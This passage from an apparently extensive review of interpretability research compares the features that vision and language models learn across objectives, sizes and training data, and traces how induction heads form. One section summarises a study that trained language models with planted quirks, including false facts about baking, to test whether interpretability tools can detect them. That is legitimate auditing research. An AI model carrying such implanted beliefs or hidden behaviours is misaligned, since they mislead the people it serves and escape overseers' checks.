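H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

An entry's normalized entropy is 1 if it is active equally often in all three models and 0 if it is active in only one. If it is active equally often in two models and never in the third, the entropy is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The values had two peaks, one at 1, with more than 1,000 entries, and one around 0.6, which seems to consist of entries active mainly in two models. Few entries were below 0.2.

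An entry could be active on 500 dogs in one model and 500 cars in another, so equal frequency doesn't show that it represents the same concept in both. The researchers therefore also measured co-firing, which occurs when an entry is active in all three models on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important entries, 50% to 80% of activations were co-fires. The average was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the ViT and 27% for DINOv2, so DINOv2 appears to share the least with the others.

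The shared entries ranged from the colour yellow and thin, wiry objects to bolts and the faces of animals in a group. They were also more important than the rest, with a correlation of 0.63 between an entry's number of co-fires and its importance, and of 0.89 among entries with more than 1,000 co-fires. But importance means the squared length of an entry's average contribution to the reconstruction, which depends on how often the entry is active. If two entries are equally strong when active, but one is active on ten times as many patches, its average contribution is ten times as large and its importance a hundred times as large. The more frequently active entry also has more chances to co-fire, so some of the correlation may only reflect frequency. Comparing entries that are active equally often would give a better idea of how much.

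The shared dictionary also misses some of what the models represent. It explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations but only 61% for SigLIP and 59% for the ViT, while separate autoencoders explained about 80%, 70% and 70%. As with crosscoders, training favours shared entries, so concepts that only one model has are the most likely to be missing. The small number of low-entropy entries is therefore weak evidence that the models have few concepts of their own.

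Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the shared dictionary with dictionaries trained separately on each model. Only 38% of the shared dictionary's directions for the ViT had a match in the separate one with a cosine similarity above 0.5, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP. They conclude that training a shared dictionary may find concepts that separate training misses. But some of the mismatch may come from retraining alone, as in Paulo and Belrose's study, and they didn't train a second separate dictionary for each model to measure how much.

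### Why DINOv2 might represent perspective

The low-entropy entries suggest what might be particular to each objective. Some that are active only in DINOv2 respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted left or right, or ground that slopes uphill. Others respond to the top faces of boxes or the rims of domes. The entries specific to SigLIP often combine a thing with its written form. One responds to both star shapes and the word "star", even when only some of the letters are visible, and another to musical instruments and printed notes.

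Thasarathan and colleagues attribute DINOv2's entries to its objective, which has two parts. In the first, one copy of the network receives a crop of an image and must match another copy's output for a different crop. Representing the shape of the scene could help, because the scene stays the same while its position and scale in the crop change. In the second, the network predicts the representation of hidden patches from the visible ones, and lines of perspective help predict what a hidden patch contains. SigLIP's entries fit its objective equally well, because a photograph of a sign with the word "star" is likely to have that word in its caption.

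These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm them. DINOv2 also differs from the other two models in its training data and many training details, and Thasarathan and colleagues mention its architecture as a possible cause. Training on more images of streets and buildings might also produce features for perspective. The study used only one trained copy of each model, so it can't rule out chance either. SigLIP may also represent vanishing points in a part of its activations that the shared dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Training a linear classifier to detect converging lines from SigLIP's activations would be a simple way to check this.

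### Keeping the architecture and data the same

Two older studies are better controlled but provide less evidence about individual concepts. In *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained copies of the convolutional network ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Three copies learned from the class labels, and three used SimCLR, a self-supervised method that trains a network to recognise when two altered versions of an image, such as different crops, come from the same original.

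The researchers compared layers using CKA, which measures how much variation two layers share. Each block of a ResNet computes an update and adds it to the block's input. Beyond the first layers, the two objectives produced updates with little in common, but the running totals stayed similar until the final layers. There, SimCLR's representations became much less sensitive to how an image had been altered, while the supervised ones came to reflect the ten classes. SimCLR also separated the classes fairly well without using labels, but supervised training didn't produce SimCLR's insensitivity to alterations.

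So two quite different objectives led to similar representations through most of the network. CKA could still have missed differences in rarer concepts. The training recipes also differed, since the SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data rather than 300, and on more heavily altered images.

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) found that differences can also appear early in a network. The study compared three vision transformers with the same layout, all trained on ImageNet without labels. Two were trained with MoCo-V3 and DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2), which reward similar outputs for different views of an image. The third was trained with MAE, which hides part of the image and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels.

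The MoCo-V3 and DINO networks had very similar representations until the last three of their twelve blocks. MAE differed from both, especially in its attention and normalisation layers, and the first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of theirs. MSN hides patches like MAE but is trained to give similar outputs for different views. Its representations were closer to those of MoCo-V3 and DINO, so hiding patches doesn't seem to cause the difference.

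To find out what the features recorded, Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw each picture from its features alone. If a detail changes from one redrawing to the next, the features probably don't record it. Objects sometimes came out facing the other way when the features came from networks that compare views, but not when they came from MAE. Training that compares views usually includes mirrored copies as views of the same image, so it discourages a network from representing left and right. MAE needs that information to put the missing pixels in the right place.

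They also tested how well a linear classifier could identify the objects in ImageNet photographs from each network's features:

| Network | Accuracy from the final layer | Accuracy from all layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| MoCo-V3 | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| MAE | 67.7% | 70.1% |

Some of MAE's information about objects is in earlier layers, and a more flexible classifier could extract a little more from its final layer. A study that looked only for linear features in the final layer would therefore underestimate what MAE represents. Thasarathan and colleagues used only the final layer of each model, so some concepts that seem particular to DINOv2 could be present in the other models' earlier layers.

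Shekhar and colleagues conclude that the objective affects representations more than the architecture does. Their evidence is strongest for objectives that compare views. A transformer and a convolutional network both trained to compare views were consistently more similar than two transformers, one trained to compare views and the other to reconstruct pixels. The result for pixel reconstruction was less clear. When the researchers compared layers at similar depths, changing the architecture lowered similarity about as much as changing the objective.

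*Objectives Matter* and the study by Grigg and colleagues compared different objectives, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how early the differences begin. Classification and SimCLR both encourage a network to ignore where an object is and exactly how it looks, whereas pixel reconstruction requires those details. The information an objective makes useful may therefore matter more than its name or whether it uses labels.

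A larger but less controlled study also found that the objective matters. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared 64 published vision models on 23 image datasets. For each dataset, the researchers computed CKA for every pair of models, then checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset were also the most similar on another. This consistency depended strongly on the training objective and little on architecture or size. It was higher among self-supervised models than among classifiers or among models trained on images with text.

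This result is about how stable the similarities are, not how large. It also can't isolate the effect of the objective because, as the researchers note, the models' objectives, architectures, sizes and training data tend to vary together. But it suggests that a comparison based on ImageNet alone may not apply to other images. Thasarathan and colleagues tested their dictionary on celebrity portraits and on photographs of textures and found broadly the same patterns of sharing. A stronger test of the DINOv2 explanation, which none of these studies ran, would apply the dictionary method to several networks with the same architecture and training images but different objectives.

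### Language models trained to fill in gaps

Language models have fewer objectives to compare. Next-token prediction trains the model to predict each token from only the text before it. Masked training hides some tokens and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides. Diffusion training also hides tokens, but the proportion varies from few to all, so the trained model can write a text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. The objective usually affects the architecture too, since next-token models let each token attend only to earlier ones, while masked and diffusion models normally allow attention in both directions.

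The best available material for comparing the first two objectives is Ettin, a set of paired models published with *Seq vs Seq* (2025). Each of its six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, has an encoder trained by masking and a decoder trained on next-token prediction. The objective has a large effect on what the models do well. On one benchmark, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3 and the 1-billion-parameter decoder scored 89.9. On another, the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 53.1 and the 1-billion-parameter encoder scored 50.7.

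Ettin also includes models that switched objective partway through. After further training on next-token prediction, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 49.1 on the second benchmark, barely above the original encoder's 48.2 and well below the 53.1 of the decoder trained on next-token prediction from the start. The decoder that switched to masking made up about two-thirds of the gap to the encoder on a third benchmark, but got slightly worse on the first. The original objective can therefore have a lasting effect, though these scores don't show whether the features changed.

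Nobody seems to have published a feature-by-feature comparison of the Ettin pairs. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used some of the models to study expressions such as "let alone" and "much less", but it tested their behaviour rather than their internal features. Early in training, both an encoder and a larger decoder improved on plausible sentences but not on implausible ones. This suggests that both relied on world knowledge before they fully learned what the expressions mean. One of the paper's measures is defined only for masked models, so it can't be used to compare the members of a pair.

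*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from inside the models about the effect of diffusion training. It compares three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, trained by next-token prediction; LLaDA, trained by diffusion; and Dream, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained further by diffusion. For every token, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its vectors in consecutive layers, which is close to 1 if a layer hardly changes the vector's direction.

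In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers, then fell. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. This suggested that LLaDA could work without some of its early layers, so Goel and colleagues tried skipping the layers that changed the vectors least. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 kept 82% with two layers skipped and only 42% with four.

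Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training causes the redundancy in LLaDA's early layers. But Dream also had diffusion training, and its similarity profile closely followed Qwen2.5's. They attribute this to the lasting influence of Dream's initial weights, which is plausible given the Ettin results and the importance of initial weights in Bencomo and colleagues' experiments. LLaDA's redundancy could also come from something other than diffusion training, such as its data or the details of its architecture. LLaDA was the only diffusion model of this scale trained from scratch that Goel and colleagues knew of, and one model isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The similarity profiles also don't show whether models learn the same concepts, since two models could have identical profiles while representing different things.

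Sparse autoencoders could help with that, and researchers have begun to train them on diffusion models. The same sentence produces different activations depending on which tokens are hidden, so *DLM-Scope* (2026) uses separate dictionaries for hidden and visible positions. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which covers four diffusion models including LLaDA and Dream, trains each dictionary on activations from a full range of masking rates. To match these features with those of a next-token model, researchers have to decide which version of the sentence counts as the same input. If "Paris" is visible to one model and hidden from the other, the second model might seem to lack a feature for cities only because the word wasn't in its input.

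### The same behaviour from different post-training

Post-training allows a closer comparison of objectives because researchers can start every run from the same trained model. In vision, Shekhar and colleagues continued training MAE with class labels. Information about classes moved into the final layer, and the model's representations became more like those of networks trained to compare views of an image. A later objective can therefore reorganise what a network learned from an earlier one.

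In language models, post-training can produce the same behaviour with very different internal traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 model organisms from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have an odd behaviour, or quirk, to test whether interpretability methods can find it. The study used three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

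There were seven training methods. Three of them add the quirk to a finished model:

- imitating example conversations that show the quirk
- reading documents that mention or imply it, such as invented news articles
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour one of two possible responses

Each of these also had a version with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. The seventh method added the quirk to the data for OLMo's original DPO stage, so the model acquired it during ordinary post-training.

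A stronger quirk would be easier to find whatever the method, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the model with the seventh kind of training. In unrelated conversations, the models showed the quirk in 0.14% of responses on average.

They then tried to detect the quirks with four methods that compare a model's activations with those of the original model. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Another added the average difference in activations back into the model to exaggerate what training had changed. The other two, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into likely output words.

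The results varied widely with the training method. Quirks from the seventh method were usually among the hardest to find with the oracle and the exaggeration test, but the ranking of the other methods changed from one quirk to the next, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

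The researchers also used the model organisms as teachers for 96 new student models, which learned the quirks by imitating their teachers' responses. Each student came from a different original model than its teacher. The oracle identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models with the same architecture. The rate was 28.9% for students whose teachers had learned by imitating conversations, but 5.6% for those whose teachers had learned through DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves a detectable trace, which students don't acquire because they learn from the teacher's ordinary way of writing.

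These results show how easily certain methods can find a quirk, not whether the model represents the concept behind it. The oracle, for example, had to identify the quirk from unrelated prompts. A preference for Italian food is easy to find this way if training shifts the model's activations towards Italian food even on a question about tax. If training affects only conversations about dinner, the test may miss the quirk, even though the model represents Italian food just as clearly when the subject comes up.

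The study doesn't fully isolate the objective either. The training methods used different kinds of text, and the researchers showed that the text alone can matter. When they taught the submarine quirk with the same methods but newly generated data, it generally became harder to find. Data order had little effect in repeated runs, but they tested this only with the cake quirk, which was hard to find in most models, so the scores had little room to vary. The models may also have differed in other ways the researchers didn't match. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists five properties to measure, including general conversational ability and how natural the activations look, and describes the study as reporting only how often the quirk appears.

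A crosscoder could show more directly which concepts post-training adds or removes, because it learns one dictionary for the model before and after. Thasarathan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lindsey and colleagues that used crosscoders for this. The two versions have the same architecture and tokenizer, and one was trained from the other's weights, so the comparison avoids most of the usual confounding differences. But standard crosscoders favour shared entries, which is a particular problem when the models share nearly everything. A new concept that affects only a few conversations about submarines would do little to reduce the reconstruction error, so it could be missing from the dictionary.

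## What do model size and training data change?

Two models can have the same architecture and training objective but differ in size or training data. The effect of size matters in practice because small models take much less compute to study. A larger model might keep a smaller one's features and add more, split them into finer ones, or replace them with features the smaller model lacks. If it mostly replaces them, researchers will learn little about large models by studying small ones.

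### Neurons in larger models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for the single neuron that best detects a given feature in language models of different sizes. Factual features, and some features of the surrounding text, had a dedicated neuron only in models that were large enough. Other features may split across several neurons in larger models. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and all-caps shouting in online posts. A search for a single capital-letters neuron would then find a less accurate detector in the large model, even though that model represents the concept in more detail.

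In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted how many neurons different models share. They ran models of about the same size from different families, such as Pythia and Qwen2.5, on 10 million tokens of text, and counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match by correlation. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. The largest models had about 50 times as many neurons as the smallest, so if α is 0.6, they had about 10 times as many shared neurons, and the shared fraction was about a fifth as large.

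Vision models had exponents in the same range. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number didn't rise systematically with size, so the trend isn't just a result of having more neurons to choose from.

Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling fraction to superposition. In a larger model, more of the most useful features can each have their own neuron, and these neurons look alike across models. But the number of less useful features grows faster, and each network mixes them differently. If this is right, the models may share many concepts that a comparison of neurons misses. As models grew, the shared neurons also became more selective and more specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics. However, the study compared neurons between models of similar size, so it doesn't show what happens to a small model's features in a larger one.

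### Comparing dictionaries across sizes

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes directly in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, and paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations were most similar. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top tokens in common, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

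For these pairs, they tested whether the two dictionaries arrange their directions the same way. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two features within each model, then checks whether the distances rank similarly in both. For example, if "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "anger" in one model, the same should be true in the other. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is more lenient. It drops the dimensions along which the features vary least, finds linear combinations of the rest that correlate as strongly as possible across the models, and averages those correlations.

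Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, which is about four times the size. Layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger one scored 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA, two measures of similarity. When they shuffled the feature pairs, the scores fell to 0.009 and 0.0004. Middle layers generally agreed most, both between the Gemma models and between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m.

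Shuffled pairs are an easy baseline to beat. They show that the matching contains information, but not how similar two models of the same size would be. Some of the paper's other comparisons help with that:

| Compared | Main difference | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | post-training | about 50% | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | size | typically 20% | 0.70 |
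| Two dictionaries for Pythia-70m | dictionary seed | 2–4% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3-8B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B | version and post-training | 7% | 0.30 |

The comparisons used different layers and different kinds of autoencoder, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the two lowest scores come from pairs of models of the same size, so factors other than size must have a large effect, including the quality of the autoencoders. Lan and colleagues trained the two Pythia-70m autoencoders on only 100 million tokens, whereas those in their main Pythia comparison were trained on about 8 billion. In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two autoencoders with different seeds scored 0.94.

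They also compared groups of features that each covered a single subject. In middle layers of the two Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The score for countries was 0.72. But between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the score for countries was 0.39, which wasn't significantly higher than the shuffled score of 0.17.

In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA peaked at 0.73 and RSA at 0.22, both in the middle layers. But the activations of paired features correlated most strongly in some early and late layers, so which layers agree most depends on the measure.

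Son and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that researchers could build interpretability tools on Gemma-2-2B and use them unchanged on Gemma-2-9B. A direction is a list of 2,304 numbers in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B model, so the tools would need a map between the two spaces. The study included no interventions to test such a map.

The Gemma comparison doesn't isolate size either, because Google trained the 9B model on about four times as much text as the smaller one. The Pythia comparison is better controlled, since Pythia models of every size learned from the same text in the same order. But Pythia-160m is both deeper and wider than Pythia-70m, with 12 layers instead of 6 and 768 dimensions instead of 512.

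Two models can also score high on whole layers and still disagree about details. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how 16 language models arrange sentences. Across all pairs of sentences, the distances in two models had an average rank correlation of about 0.53. Across only each sentence's nearest neighbours, the closest 0.5% of the collection, the correlation was about 0.10. Two models might agree that a sentence about tax is far from one about football, but disagree about which other sentence on tax is closest. Some of the drop may be statistical, since a correlation is usually lower over a narrow range of values.

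These 16 models differ in family and objective as well as size. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) also included models from several families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and reported that the models share relations within and between concepts. This agreement across sizes is consistent with the claim that larger models converge, but doesn't establish it.

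### The size of the dictionary

A larger dictionary can split features even if the model stays the same, as Paulo and Belrose noted. Suppose a small dictionary has one entry that is active for any day of the week, while a larger dictionary for the same model has a separate entry for each day. If all seven days are equally common, the correlation between the general entry and the one for Monday is about 1/√7, or 0.38. A researcher who used the small dictionary for a small model and the large one for a large model could mistake this low correlation for an effect of model size.

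Using the same number of dictionary entries for both models only partly solves the problem. Lan and colleagues used 16,384 entries for each Gemma-2 model, which gives 7.1 entries per dimension for the 2B model but only 4.6 for the 9B model. If the larger model represents more concepts, its dictionary has to group them more coarsely, which could hide the splitting that a comparison of sizes should detect.

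Lan and colleagues varied the number of dictionary entries and found no clear trend in the similarity scores. But they used the autoencoders trained on 100 million tokens, for which very few pairs passed the filters, and they didn't test for splitting. A better test would be to train dictionaries of several sizes on both models. If the small model also has a separate entry for Monday once its dictionary is large enough, the split comes from the dictionary. If only the large model ever has one, whatever the dictionary size, the model itself is the more likely cause.

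### Depth and width

Adding layers or making each layer wider increases a model's size. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, compared the two methods in models based on T5, a transformer that learns to fill in missing stretches of text. They tested whether the models learn grammar from sentence structure or from word order.

In one task, a model must turn statements like "The dog will bark" into questions like "Will the dog bark?" Two rules fit all the training examples. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark." The hierarchical rule correctly produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", whereas the linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

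Mueller and Linzen used published versions of T5 that differ from a standard version in only one dimension, all trained on the same web text. They trained each version further on the question task and plotted its accuracy on unfamiliar sentences against its number of parameters, with both on the same scale. The slope was 0.70 when the number of layers varied, compared with 0.25 for the width of the feed-forward layers and 0.13 for the size of the token vectors. A wide model with four layers in each half did no better than a narrow one with twelve, although it had more parameters. The wide model did significantly worse on a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones.

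Their second experiment favours depth less clearly. They trained new models on 10 million words of Wikipedia and measured how often each moved the right verb. Accuracy rose from 8% with two layers to 46% with eight, and hardly changed with sixteen. But among eight-layer models, increasing the width also raised accuracy from 7% to 46%, before it fell to 26% in the widest model. They trained each design only once, so some of these differences may be due to the random seed.

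*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) also found diminishing returns from adding layers. Deeper models generally handled new combinations of familiar elements better, even after the researchers controlled for the models' better text prediction. Most of the improvement came from adding the first few layers, and on several tests extra depth soon stopped helping.

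Both studies measured performance, which is weak evidence about which concepts a model has learned. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) examined the internals of a small transformer that did reasonably well on a compositional generalisation task. The part of the network that generalised best used syntactic features but also depended on non-syntactic ones. A deeper model may therefore give more correct answers without representing grammar the way a linguist would expect.

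### Sentence structure in the training data

The training text had an even larger effect in Mueller and Linzen's study. They trained the same eight-layer design on different kinds of text and measured how much of each it needed to pass 50% accuracy on unfamiliar questions. It needed only five million words of speech to children, compared with 100 million words of web text or Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier language, and a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia. Adding the speech to children to 100 million words of web text or Wikipedia didn't help.

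These collections differ in vocabulary, sentence length and topic, so the experiment can't identify which difference matters. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) isolated sentence structure by generating artificial text. They focused on centre embedding, in which a clause separates a subject from its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here."

Their transformers learned the question task from examples that always fit both rules. Some training sets also contained statements that the model only had to repeat. Qin and colleagues varied only these statements and trained models from 50 seeds on each set. Every model answered familiar kinds of question perfectly. Without centre-embedded statements to repeat, all 50 models failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the statements had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured that rule.

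In a second task, the proportion of training sentences with centre embedding also mattered. The models had to change verbs from the past to the present tense, which requires finding the subject to choose between "is" and "are". When only 5% of the training sentences had centre embedding, most models did worse than chance on unfamiliar sentences without it, because they tended to match the verb to the nearest noun. As the proportion rose to 50%, most learned to match the verb to its subject.

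Qin and colleagues suggest that a rule based on nearby words works well for simple sentences but becomes inefficient when clauses of different lengths separate subjects from their verbs. Models trained on few sentence structures tended to memorise individual patterns, while those trained on many learned a general rule, though not necessarily the hierarchical one.

Mixed data made the random seed more important. When 10% of the statements lacked centre embedding, some runs' accuracy on unfamiliar questions kept rising and falling during training. The runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0%, depending on the seed. The data therefore determined how likely a model was to learn each rule, but not which rule a particular model learned.

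Speech to children helps in one study and complicated sentences help in the other, but these findings may be compatible. Mueller and Linzen point out that their simpler text may have helped because of its smaller vocabulary, its simpler grammar or both. A smaller vocabulary could make grammatical patterns easier to learn even if some centre-embedded sentences are still necessary. Testing this would require varying vocabulary and sentence structure separately.

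Later research suggests that varied training data matters for more than grammar. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies, two from 2025, that found models can systematically combine concepts only if those concepts appear in varied contexts during training. Two models could therefore both have a feature for a concept but differ in how well they use it in new combinations.

### Repeated text

Training data often contains the same text many times, because developers repeat high-quality sources or fail to remove duplicates. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this repetition by training transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main experiment, 90% of the tokens were new text and the rest were copies of a small sample.

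The damage was greatest at a moderate number of repeats. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a normal model half its size. Hernandez and colleagues offer a rough calculation to explain why. The average error is about 2.0 for the larger model, 2.2 for a model half its size and 0 on memorised text. If the larger model uses half its capacity to memorise the repeated tenth, its average error during training is

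0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though it harms everything else. The model can't memorise a large sample that appears only a few times, and memorising a tiny one takes little capacity.

Repeated training data harmed copying more than general text prediction. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repeats, models predicted ordinary text as well as models at most 1.15 times smaller. On a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated eleven times in a row, they performed only as well as models three times smaller. When the name "Dursley" reappeared in a text, a normal two-layer model gave its final piece a 92% probability, while a model trained on repeated data gave it 10%.

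Induction heads probably account for part of this. Hernandez and colleagues scored how strongly attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. With 3% repeated data, this score fell to the level of a model 1.5 or 2 times smaller (the paper gives both figures). At higher proportions of repeated data, the score didn't consistently fall more than general performance did. They also looked for the cause in a two-layer model, but couldn't tell whether its induction head had become weaker or other heads were interfering with it.

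Still, the experiment is strong evidence that data alone can damage a circuit, since the architecture, objective and total number of training tokens stayed the same. So if one of two released models has weaker induction heads, repeated training text could explain the difference, rather than the models' designs. To rule that out, a researcher would need to know how much duplicate text each model saw, which developers often don't disclose.

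### Different languages

Changing the language of the training data changes the grammar a model has to learn. *The Same But Different* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared circuits in English and Chinese models. The models used the same circuit for grammatical processes shared by both languages, even when each model had been trained on only one language. For processes found in only one language, such as marking tense on English verbs, multilingual models used additional components specific to that language.

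The separately trained models weren't a controlled test of language, but this weakens a finding of similar circuits less than it would weaken a finding of different ones. If models trained on different text still develop the same circuit, the shared grammatical task is a plausible reason. The language-specific components are informative because they appear within a single multilingual model, which uses the same architecture and weights for both languages.

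Biderman and colleagues cite research in which models trained in exactly the same way learned some languages more easily than others. They also note that when developers describe their models' training data, it is often at least 90% English. The features and circuits that researchers find in these models may therefore reflect English more than language in general.

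## Do concepts appear in the same order during training?

Most of the comparisons so far used finished models, but two models can end up looking alike after developing differently. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that started training with four layers and gained the rest when the researchers duplicated existing layers. Its twelve strongest induction heads traced back to only four heads in the original small model. In a model with all its layers from the start, twelve such heads would have formed separately, though a list of the finished heads might look much the same.

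Checkpoints can also show what a component was for, if it did something early in training that the finished model no longer needs. A large model's own checkpoints can be a better guide to it than a smaller model is. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues cite research in which partly trained copies of a model were better than fully trained smaller models at predicting which text the finished model would memorise.

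### How an induction head works

Researchers have studied the development of induction heads more than that of any other component. Queries and keys explain how the two heads of the induction circuit work together. In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, they predict C as follows:

1. At the third position, a previous-token head attends to the second position and adds information about B to the vector for C. That vector now contains both "this token is C" and "the token before it was B".
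2. At the fifth position, the current token is B. An induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any key containing "the token before it was B".
3. The key at the third position matches, so the head attends there and copies C.

The letters can stand for any tokens, so the circuit also works on sequences that never appeared in the training data. Researchers use this to find induction heads. They give a model a string of random tokens twice in a row, so that knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help, and score each head by how much it attends to the token that induction would copy.

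### An abrupt change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the large models, this was 1 to 2% of the way through training. One-layer models never developed induction heads, because the circuit needs one head to use the output of another in an earlier layer.

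In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference in error rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. It was about the same in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

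The change sometimes made predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads and this improvement could have appeared together without one causing the other. To test this, the researchers changed how attention heads compute their keys:

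new kⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key for token j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ converts α to a value between 0 and 1. A head can mix the previous token's key into the current one, so it no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use earlier text, and deeper models learned to do so sooner.

In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this test on their largest models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints for each of those. They pointed out that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at that time, which would allow other mechanisms to develop too.

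### What determines the timing

Models might develop induction heads at the same time simply because they have the same training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (the number of texts per update) and context sizes (the length of each text in tokens). They found that a simple formula predicts the number of updates before induction heads start to form:

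U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the batch size and C the context size. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before the heads form by about 23% but increases the number of tokens the model sees by about 55%. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect, and the timing hardly varied in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with other seeds.

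How often token pairs recurred in the training text affected how quickly induction heads strengthened, but not when they first appeared. No induction heads formed when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter.

All the Pythia models have the same batch and context sizes, so the formula predicts that induction heads will appear at the same step in each of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that all models learn on the same schedule. Models with different batch or context sizes could develop induction heads after very different amounts of text.

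### Learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, by which they meant any improvement in prediction from earlier text. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, tall: short, up:" should answer "down", which it can't copy because the word doesn't appear in the prompt.

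In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving opposites. They then inserted that average into the model while it processed a prompt with scrambled answers, and checked whether the right answer became more likely.

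The researchers tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads score highly as both induction heads and function vector heads, so when they removed induction heads, they kept the top function vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed performance on the example-based tasks about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads did much more damage. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

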